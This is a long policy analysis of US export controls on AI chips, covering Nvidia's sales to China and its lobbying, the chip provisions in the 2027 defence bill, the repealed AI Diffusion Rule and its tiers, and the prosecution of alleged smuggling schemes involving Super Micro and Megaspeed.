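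The industry's argument assumes that Chinese companies choose their own chips. It looks weaker if Washington decides which chips to offer and Beijing then decides which to let in. Beijing can first make sure that Huawei sells everything it can produce. It can then admit enough Nvidia chips to meet the remaining demand, which gives China more compute, or keep them out and accept having less. Huawei loses no customers either way. American sales hurt Huawei only if Beijing lets Chinese companies buy freely.

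Beijing has shown little sign of wanting Chinese companies to rely on American chips. In July 2025, weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. That September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The day after Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China, the same newspaper reported that the Ministry of State Security was considering making buyers explain why Huawei's products would not meet their needs. Phillips-Robins interprets these moves as a plan to keep customers on Huawei and use foreign chips for whatever Huawei cannot supply.

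Sales in 2026 fit this account. Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly been pressing their government for access to H200s, and by April Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million. Yet Roll Call reported in September that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter. Nvidia said the licences had not attracted much interest. Nash (2026) wrote in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that documents showed the administration approving huge chip sales to Chinese companies. If Washington approved far more than China bought, Beijing was probably limiting the trade more than Washington was for much of 2026. But licences granted only in May left little time for second-quarter deliveries, so later figures will be a better test.

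Both sides can cite Beijing's efforts to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips. Beijing presumably does so because it considers dependence on Nvidia dangerous, which supports the industry's view that this dependence is valuable to the United States. But if Beijing can prevent the dependence whenever it likes, Washington can't count on gaining it by allowing chip sales.

Selling China chips while withholding the machines that make them could strengthen the dependence strategy. Phillips-Robins argues that taking Huawei's customers would work best alongside tougher limits on chipmaking equipment. The American industry has opposed those limits as well, which is in tension with its stated worry about Chinese chipmaking. Equipment makers would also lose sales under the limits.

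### How many chips

A government that has decided to sell chips to China must still decide how many. Phillips-Robins and Tan take the decision to sell as given and propose managing the ratio of American to Chinese total computing power, which they put at roughly ten to one, and probably between nine and twelve to one. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that unrestricted exports would let China buy over 2 million H200s in a year and would cut the American lead to between 1.2 and 5 to one. If China bought a couple of hundred thousand chips, the United States would keep a large advantage, and many of those chips would replace ones that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled in or rented abroad.

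Moolenaar has proposed a strict version that would allow sales only while the United States had at least ten times as much data-centre compute as China. Suppose the United States has the equivalent of 10 million H200s and China has 900,000. China could then buy 100,000 before sales had to stop. But the two estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by 600,000 chips, or about 450,000 H200s. If the regulator had used the low estimate and the high one was right, China would have 1.35 million, the ratio would be 7.4 to one, and the rule should have allowed no sales.

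Better measurement would help here, although a reporting device on Nvidia's chips would reveal nothing about Huawei's factories. Phillips-Robins and Tan add that American intelligence agencies are not set up to make this kind of commercial estimate, and that an annual figure would lock in any mistake for a year. They suggest choosing the ratio according to which error would be worse. A government that fears strengthening China more than losing sales can leave a wide margin or sell nothing.

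### The GAIN AI Act and Nvidia's lobbying

Congress first tried to limit the new sales through the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. A supporter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) summarised it as "serve American buyers first". The Senate put the measure into its version of the annual defence bill, to which lawmakers often attach unrelated measures because Congress passes one every year.

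Nvidia said the bill addressed a problem that did not exist, because it never kept chips from American customers to supply others. If so, American buyers would seldom have used their right to buy first, and the bill would mainly have added paperwork and delay. Otherwise, each chip sold to China left an American company waiting. The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business supported the bill. Both buy enormous numbers of Nvidia chips and would have been among the first to be supplied, so this was partly a commercial fight between Nvidia and its customers.

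Nvidia's public campaign presented the bill, which Republicans had proposed, as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers". Nvidia also quickly increased its lobbying in Washington. Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, reports that the company spent over $1.7 million in the first half of 2025, up from $350,000 a year earlier, and another $1.9 million in the third quarter. Legis1 also reports that Nvidia hired the lobbying firm BGR, which assigned it five lobbyists. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) treats the company as a driver of the industry's rising lobbying spending.

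Nvidia also lobbied through trade associations. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, published on 1 December 2026, describes an effort of nearly $10.5 million to persuade federal lawmakers to let the industry keep selling technology to China. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped direct that lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long sat on the board. The figure cannot simply be added to Nvidia's own spending, because an association acts for many companies.

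The $10.5 million is about 0.02 per cent of the $50 billion in sales at stake. If it raised the chance of keeping those sales by one percentage point, it would add $500 million in expected revenue. Personal access may have mattered more than money. CBS News' sources said that Teter spoke with government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. Teter also oversees Nvidia's compliance work, according to AFP's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Faces US Congress as CEO Deflects Scrutiny* (2026), so the same executive was responsible for obeying the export rules and for lobbying to loosen them.

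In December 2025 negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act from the final defence bill. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) says that Nvidia led the lobbying against it and that the White House backed the effort. Trump announced the H200 sales within days. It is hard to tell how much of this Nvidia's lobbying achieved, because administration officials already believed that exporting American technology was the way to win the AI race, and so had their own reasons to dislike the bill.

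### The defence bill for 2027

In 2026, supporters of tighter controls tried again with three bills. The Chip Security Act covers chip tracking, and the other two cover what American and allied companies may sell.

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 30 April with three Democrats and two other Republicans as its first cosponsors. It would require a licence for each export of advanced AI chips to China and other "countries of concern", and forbid blanket approvals, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). It would also write into law, for 18 months, the administration's existing ban on sales to those countries of the most advanced chips, Nvidia's Blackwell line. The administration could still license the H200, which is a generation older, case by case. The main practical change is that a president could no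 longer offer Blackwell chips to Beijing in a trade negotiation. Elizabeth Warren, one of the Democratic cosponsors, argued during Xi's visit to Washington in September that Congress should set the policy for this reason.

The Match Act would require the Commerce and State departments to work with allied countries to keep chipmaking equipment from manufacturers in adversary nations. If an ally did not adopt the controls, the United States would apply its own rules to that country's companies. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, whose older deep ultraviolet machines some Chinese companies can still buy. Chris McGuire, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, told Reuters that the final version is softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. *US House set to consider defense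 bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) also reports his view that the package would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

The bills had strong support well before the autumn. On 14 July, news outlets reported that all three would go into the Senate's defence bill, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes the Chinese embassy's protest from a couple of days later. That month's votes give little evidence of members' views on chips. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's defence bill because of the war in Iran, and the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed for the same reason (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

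The industry kept opposing the measures while the bill was on hold until the elections. On 3 September, groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the tracking bill and the Match Act. Anthropic did not join the campaign. At the end of the month, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that the two chipmakers were pressing the administration to remove or soften the export provisions, much as Nvidia had done the year before.

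Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. He gave it on 3 December, and on 8 December a senior House Republican released the final text, which included all three measures. The chip provisions are part of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which also covers water projects and forest management and includes military spending that Trump wants. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), thinks Trump will have to sign almost anything in it. When the text came out, the House had not yet voted, so the measures were not law.

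### How much the scandal changed

Nvidia's leadership became a political problem between September and December. Huang resigned in November after the disclosure of his personal relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. American officials allege that the former executive has links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Prosecutors are also investigating whether Megaspeed helped smuggle Nvidia products to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia reinstated Huang eleven days after he resigned, and Trump vouched for him. In early December, Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information.

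The Business Times credits the new criticism of Huang with pushing lawmakers to back the package, and Banks said the hearing had made the case for passing it "now". The timing supports this account, since Scott approved the measures on the day he chaired Huang's hearing. But the scandal cannot explain why the bills were in the Senate's draft in July, or why Republican leaders still agreed to include them in September.

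It more plausibly affected whether the measures stayed in the bill. The GAIN AI Act had also reached the Senate's defence bill, but it was dropped in the last weeks of negotiation, when a company with friends in the White House has the most influence. When negotiations reached the same stage in 2026, Nvidia's chief executive and top lawyer were answering questions from congressional investigators. Even so, on 3 December Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at no more than 65 per cent.

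The two years differ in other ways, so the scandal cannot fully explain the last stage either. The AI Overwatch Act mostly codifies a ban that the administration already had, whereas the GAIN AI Act would have added a new requirement to every sale. Negotiators softened the Match Act. The public also seems to have supported the bills. In a survey that the Ronald Reagan Institute published on the day of the hearing, 57 per cent supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced chips and 36 per cent opposed them. With only two defence bills to compare, nobody can say how much each factor mattered.

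No change in technology explains the different results. Officials already had the power to refuse licences for the H20 and the H200, and they refused them for the H20 for three months in 2025. Even perfect chip tracking would not have led an administration that wanted the sales to block them. Better evidence about Chinese chipmaking might have changed some members' minds, because part of the disagreement is sincere and concerns whether bans work.

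A chip that can run AI models but not train them, which Heim and colleagues want explored, could also ease the dispute. If Nvidia could build one, Washington might be less afraid to allow its sale to China, and Nvidia would keep its customers there. The H20 was a crude attempt at such a chip. Beijing would still have to let companies buy the new chip, and its regulator had already alleged that the H20 contained hidden controls.

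## The AI Diffusion Rule: sovereignty and the objections of allies

A ban on selling chips to China achieves little if Chinese companies can get the same chips in Malaysia. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to solve this problem with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule made advanced AI chips subject to licensing everywhere and capped the number most countries could receive. No government has come closer to a worldwide scheme for allocating compute. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

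### Three tiers of countries

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule in a database of AI laws, lists 18 favoured countries besides the United States. Ten are members of the European Union, including France and Germany. The others are Britain, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could install as many chips there as they liked. China, Russia and some twenty other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused chips.

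All other countries, about 150 according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*, fell into a middle tier. A company's tier depended on both the nationality of its ultimate owner and the chips' destination. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* gives the example of the Swedish carmaker Volvo, which would have counted as Chinese because China's Geely owns most of it.

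The rule gave each middle-tier country an allowance of chips, measured with the same performance score as the controls on China. The total allowance for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 each. Once a country had used it up, the Commerce Department would refuse further licences. Governments that gave Washington security assurances could get up to twice as much.

Under the rule's exemption for small orders, a company could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the national cap. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) points out that a buyer could set up several shell organisations and use the exemption for each. Thirty of them could have imported 51,000 chips in one year, more than the country's three-year cap.

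Trusted data-centre operators could also exceed the cap. A company from a favoured country could apply for "universal" status and then build across the middle tier, as long as it kept at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in favoured countries and put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A cloud provider with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed 70,000 in Malaysia. Companies from the middle tier could apply for "national" status, which allowed each about 100,000 H100s per country by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by 2027.

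In return, operators had to accept close supervision. They had to report their chips to the US government twice a year, pass an annual outside security audit, vet their staff and stop depending on advanced Chinese chips. The rule also forbade windows in server rooms. Applicants for national status had to list their customers and explain how they could prove that the chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

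The rule also controlled model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a model. Exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models required a licence, and users outside the favoured countries could expect a refusal. The threshold was initially 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Unlike the European threshold, it could rise automatically, because the rule exempted any model that took less compute than it would take to match the best published model. Developers could avoid the control by publishing their weights. CSIS worried that this would push middle-tier countries towards open models, where China is the most prolific developer.

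### What the cap meant for Malaysia

A cap of 50,000 H100s, which CSIS prices at roughly $1.25 billion, would not have constrained most countries, but it would have constrained Malaysia. Malaysia had 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2023, and CSIS cites projections of about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, nearly half of it designed for Nvidia's most advanced chips. At the power consumption that Sastry and colleagues assume, 50,000 H100s draw a little over 60 megawatts before cooling, which is less than 4 per cent of the capacity Malaysia was preparing for such chips.

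Newer chips are more powerful, so fewer of them fit under the cap. CSIS converts the cap of 50,000 H100s into about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s. The total computing power is the same, but it would have been a smaller fraction of frontier computing power each year as American clusters grew.

Trusted operators could have filled some of the gap, though not easily. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably break the 7 per cent limit. A Malaysian company could have sought national status, but many firms in the region use Chinese networking equipment because it is cheap, and replacing it would have been slow and expensive. Malaysia's boom also relied on Chinese tenants. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, about ten times what the full national cap of H100s would have drawn.

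### Who objected

The rule put ten European Union members in the top tier and 17 in the middle one, even though goods and services are supposed to move freely within the EU's single market. The European Commission protested on the day the rule was published that EU members were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland and the Baltic states had supported American security policy more strongly than most, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine, but were still placed in the middle tier. CSIS suspects that the United States also unofficially considered whether each country's own export controls were strict enough to stop chips from being diverted elsewhere.

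India and Israel complained that they were not among the favoured countries. India also had a practical grievance, because Carnegie expected it to reach the cap quickly. CSIS attributes Switzerland's placement in the same tier as Yemen to Swiss neutrality.

Nvidia called the rule misguided, and Oracle executive Ken Glueck attacked it in a series of blog posts. Brookings objected that Washington would create an artificial shortage and then let a few American companies decide who got the chips. Microsoft could expect trusted status as one of those companies, but in February 2025 it asked the new administration to drop the caps on middle-tier countries.

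Some middle-tier countries stood to gain. The United Arab Emirates had needed a licence for every advanced chip since 2023, so a fixed allowance and a published route to a larger one were an improvement. CSIS expected the Emirates to welcome the rule.

The Biden administration argued that the world's AI should run on American technology and that the United States should not "offshore this critical technology", as the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put it. Carnegie thought the rule's basic structure was sensible and its mistakes fixable. It recommended adding the rest of the EU, Israel and Switzerland to the favoured group, giving India a higher cap, abolishing the 7 per cent limit and cutting the small-order exemption to about 300 H100s.

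### Repeal, and the deals that followed

In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The administration issued no replacement for 18 months and negotiated with individual countries instead.

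The largest deals were in the Gulf. On a visit to Abu Dhabi that month, President Trump announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus, which the Emirati company G42 would build with American partners. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, or about 133,000 H100s at CSIS's conversion rate. Each authorisation was more than two and a half times the old cap for a whole country, and a third more than the Biden rule would have allowed a trusted national operator by the end of that year.

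Carnegie had warned before the repeal that the government lacked the staff to negotiate dozens of such deals. The Biden administration had spent months helping to arrange a single partnership, between Microsoft and G42. The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, tried to standardise the process by promoting packages of American chips, models and software to foreign buyers. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) invited public comments on the program that October. In early 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that it was preparing new export rules but denied that it was bringing back Biden's, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

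A new rule came out on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights. It restricts Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad and requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American company could install in Malaysia without one.

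The new rule names five countries, while the old one capped chip exports to about 150, so it offends fewer governments. But Carnegie predicted in May 2025 that controls on a few smuggling hotspots would only move the smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to other parts of Asia or to Latin America, and force Washington to keep adding countries. The new list includes Brazil, which fits that prediction.

### Permission that another state can withdraw

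Before the Diffusion Rule existed, France's AI Commission made a version of the sovereignty argument against Biden's 2023 executive order, complaining that it reinforced American dominance by "slowing the development of foreign AI capabilities". The rule later put France in its top tier, so this objection did not come only from countries that Washington had left out. Bernabei and colleagues expect other countries with young AI industries, including Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, to be reluctant to join an American-led regime that might restrict those industries.

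Critics argue that a country needs decades of reliable access to computing power if its hospitals, tax office and army run on it, and should not depend on a permission that another state can withdraw. The Diffusion Rule gave them plenty of evidence. Licences would generally have lasted a year, officials would have reviewed the allowances annually after 2027, and a trusted operator could have lost its status if either government ended the agreement behind it. Malaysia's position then changed again with the repeal and once more with the new licence requirement, all within two years.

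CSIS also argued that, although few middle-tier countries were likely to train frontier models anyway, telling a country that it will probably lose affects its status differently from telling it "you are not allowed to try". CSIS expected these countries to try to climb into the top tier, but warned that some might band together to develop mid-tier AI that gave them enough autonomy to drift slowly away from American control.

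Many countries have little computing power to protect. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, mapped where the largest cloud companies keep their AI chips. They call countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North" and those whose chips are more useful for running finished models the "Compute South". Countries with no public-cloud AI chips are the "Compute Desert". A government can most easily regulate machines on its own territory, so a desert country has little say over the AI its citizens use. The cap would have made no immediate difference to these countries. Developing countries have instead asked for a share of the world's compute, and Bernabei and colleagues quote a UN advisory body's call for "federated access".

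Other governments have tried to build more computing capacity at home. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A single gigafactory in Poland would have needed at least twice as many chips as the national cap allowed. Such a project gives Europe control of the building and the data, but the gigafactory still depends on American chips unless Europe can buy or make others.

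In September 2026, Malaysia was seriously evaluating Huawei's chips for a 2 billion ringgit project to give the country more control over its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Choosing them would have made Malaysia the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Сизов's *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (2026). Huawei was also bidding to build a data centre for Egypt's government, and the Trump administration was working on a rival offer.

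In late October the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and asked him to include American companies in the project. Malaysia is now preparing two systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026). 凤凰网's *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Bloomberg report, adds that Washington offered $50 million towards the American system, about a tenth of the original project's cost. IBM would lead the American group, which includes Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. Malaysian officials were unhappy with the request and are still deciding which government data each system should hold.

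### Dependence with assured access

The main reply to the sovereignty argument is that most states accept dependence on American chips if the supply is reliable. Every country in the top tier depends on American chip designs, and the Gulf states agreed to American conditions once the quantities were large enough. Huawei is a limited alternative because its chips are slower and China needs most of them itself.

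Malaysia's behaviour in November 2026 supports the reply. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026), and its government told operators to obey the new American rule. It also asked Washington to clarify the requirements so that it could notify 117 approved projects (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*, 2026). Bankers had already put about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres on hold (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). With so much investment at risk, Malaysia couldn't easily refuse to comply.

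But Malaysia may be complying because it has no good alternative yet. It accepted American rules for commercial data centres, where the worst outcome is lost investment, but kept a Chinese system for part of its government's own data. It did so even though American export restrictions will not affect the American-backed system, according to 凤凰网. Paying for two systems is expensive insurance that a government would not need if it completely trusted either supplier.

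### What stopped the rule

The change of government best explains the repeal. The officials who wrote the rule had left office four months earlier, and their successors preferred to trade chips for concessions one country at a time. Foreign governments had no power to block the rule, though their protests gave the administration one of its stated reasons for repealing it. The administration has imposed tariffs and chip controls over similar protests, so it could have ignored these too.

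Most of the allies' complaints were also about their place in the scheme. India and Israel wanted to be in the favoured group, and the European Commission wanted all its members treated alike. Carnegie's longer list of favoured countries would have met most of these objections without abolishing the tiers. It would have done less for Malaysia, or for Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips everywhere.

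The rule's complexity made it easier to attack. The rule filled 41 pages of the Federal Register, and CSIS counts 19 requirements for trusted operators. Yet the new administration could have simplified it and chose not to, and its own rule of November 2026 is not simple either. Complexity would have mattered more if the rule had taken effect, because officials would have had to process the applications and check the reports. Since companies never had to comply, nobody knows whether the Commerce Department could have handled that work.

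Better technology for tracking chips would probably have changed the rule's design without saving it. CSIS interprets the caps as an admission that American officials could not monitor every data centre, so they limited the number of spare chips that might reach China. If they could have easily confirmed where each chip was and who was using it, they could have allowed countries like Malaysia to buy more. They would still have wanted the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries, which was the rule's other purpose. Chips that sent this information to Washington would also have given governments worried about sovereignty a new reason to buy from Huawei.

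The United States could impose the Diffusion Rule alone because it controlled the chips. An international regime would need the consent of many of the same middle-tier countries, and they would have good reason to ask for supply guarantees that the next American president could not cancel.

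## Smuggled chips and rented chips: the agencies and laws behind enforcement

American export rules apply when someone ships or resells a chip, but no official stays with the chip afterwards. A buyer in Malaysia, for example, can send it on to China, or keep it and rent it to a Chinese company over the internet. Sending it on is a crime, but the government has difficulty catching the people who do it. Renting it out was legal for years, and lawyers disagree about how far the Commerce Department can restrict it without a new statute.

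### How chips reach China

Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, which usually install eight in a machine and sell the machines to cloud companies and distributors. A smuggler needs a customer in this chain whose orders look ordinary. Until November 2026, exporters could generally send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand without a licence, so companies there made convenient buyers. Some are real cloud providers, while others are shells with an address and a bank account but no real business. The buyer tells the server maker that the servers are for its own data centre, then hands them to a freight firm that repacks them for China. If officials blacklist the buyer, its owners can register another company.

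Nobody knows how many chips take this route. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate, 140,000, is more than two-thirds of the number the Trump administration thought Huawei could make in 2025. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20.

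Court cases give firmer numbers, but only for schemes that somebody noticed. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported in November 2026 that a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers. At eight chips each, that would be about 7,300 chips.

### The Super Micro case

The largest known prosecution began in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro, a Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. Sun pleaded guilty in October. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals", according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based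 Megaspeed* (2026).

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the prosecutors' allegations, which they still have to prove against Liaw. Brokers with customers in China told Liaw and Chang what those customers wanted. Liaw and Chang then had executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, order the servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

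The court documents do not give a number of chips, but the prices allow a rough estimate. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000 to $500,000, then $2.5 billion buys 40,000 to 67,000 chips, and $510 million buys 8,000 to 14,000. The upper figure for the whole scheme is more than the Biden administration would have allowed an ordinary middle-tier country over three years.

Orders this large worried Super Micro's compliance staff, who put shipments on hold and started audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which is based on the March indictment, describes how the defendants allegedly got past these checks. Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. Liaw pressed the compliance team to "speed up their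 compliance review", according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026).

For the inspections, the group allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers. Super Micro's auditors saw some of them in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department check that December, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and moved them onto the replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

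An inspector could have exposed this trick without any new technology, by switching on some of the machines. If a tenth of the servers in a warehouse are fake and the inspector tests machines at random, the chance that 44 tests all find real ones is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1 per cent. If half are fake, the chance that ten tests all find real ones is about one in a thousand. But the inspector must be free to choose the machines and have time to test them, and someone must repeat the tests later, because a genuine server can be moved the day after a visit. A chip that reported its own location would remove most of that work.

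The company's existing checks had also raised the alarm. If the allegations are true, the scheme continued because senior people at the manufacturer were helping it, and better paperwork would not have stopped them. Government inspectors who did not answer to Liaw would have been harder to evade.

### The investigation of Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, rents out computing power for training AI models and was one of Nvidia's largest customers. *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official chronology. The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, American agents and Singaporean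 police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, and Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

Little else happened in public until 23 November 2026, when Commerce put Megaspeed and several related companies on its Entity List. Firms need a licence to sell American goods, software or technology to a listed company, and officials normally refuse it. The seven companies added that day also included a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*. Officials cited a "significant risk" of diversion but made no finding that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed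 and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the next day that his country's own investigation would continue (AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

On 8 December, American prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the Super Micro case alongside Liaw and Chang, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that Shao financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and arranged shipment to China. His companies allegedly were fronts that hid who the orders were for, and one of them develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Shao is believed to be in China, beyond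 the reach of American courts.

According to Gulf News, prosecutors now allege that Megaspeed helps divert Nvidia chips to China while presenting itself as a legitimate cloud provider. They have not charged the company. Megaspeed says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has procedures for complying with export law. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company also says it cooperated with American inspections, and that it has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A few days before the new charges, Jensen Huang told Congress that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips.

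Seventeen months passed between the inspection and the blacklisting, and Commerce needed no new technology or law to act sooner. Investigators sometimes have a good reason to wait, since suspects may destroy evidence once a listing is public. Politics may also have played a part. According to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026), the November listing was the department's first since October 2025, when President Trump agreed his trade truce with Xi. The timing is consistent with the administration not wanting to provoke Beijing, but nobody has shown that this is why Megaspeed stayed off the list. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company by then, so the delay mattered most for other suppliers and for chips Megaspeed already had.

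### The Bureau of Industry and Security

Within the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this work. It writes the export rules, decides on licences, runs the Entity List and investigates violations. It covers far more than chips, including machine tools, aircraft parts and the controls on Russia.

Congress gave the bureau $191 million for the 2025 financial year and about $235 million for 2026, an increase of 23 per cent, though the administration had asked for considerably more. The bureau's 2025 budget was about 0.15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, which was $130 billion. The servers that the Super Micro defendants allegedly sent to China in about three weeks were worth more than twice the bureau's 2026 budget.

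The US Bureau of Industry and Security has fewer than 600 employees, and only about a dozen of its officers work abroad. In 2025 a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Center for a New American Security, while Malaysia alone was preparing gigawatts of data-centre capacity. At one site a day, that officer would have had little time for anything beyond a first visit to each large customer, and none for the repeated checks that detect servers being moved out later.

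Licensing has suffered too. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stalled, and an official called it the longest backlog in more than thirty years. In the 2023 financial year, an application took an average of 38 days. Reuters' sources blamed staff departures and the bureau's leadership, so a larger budget alone might not have cleared the backlog. Slow licensing mostly hurts honest exporters, because smugglers don't apply. But the same specialists also have to judge whether a buyer in Kuala Lumpur is real, and since November 2026 they have had to license chip sales to five more countries.

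The Commerce and Justice Departments report that seventeen people have been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and that export-control penalties have been eighteen times as large as under Biden. These figures show that prosecutors can bring cases under existing law. They are little help in estimating what share of smugglers get caught, because prosecutions could rise through better detection or more smuggling.

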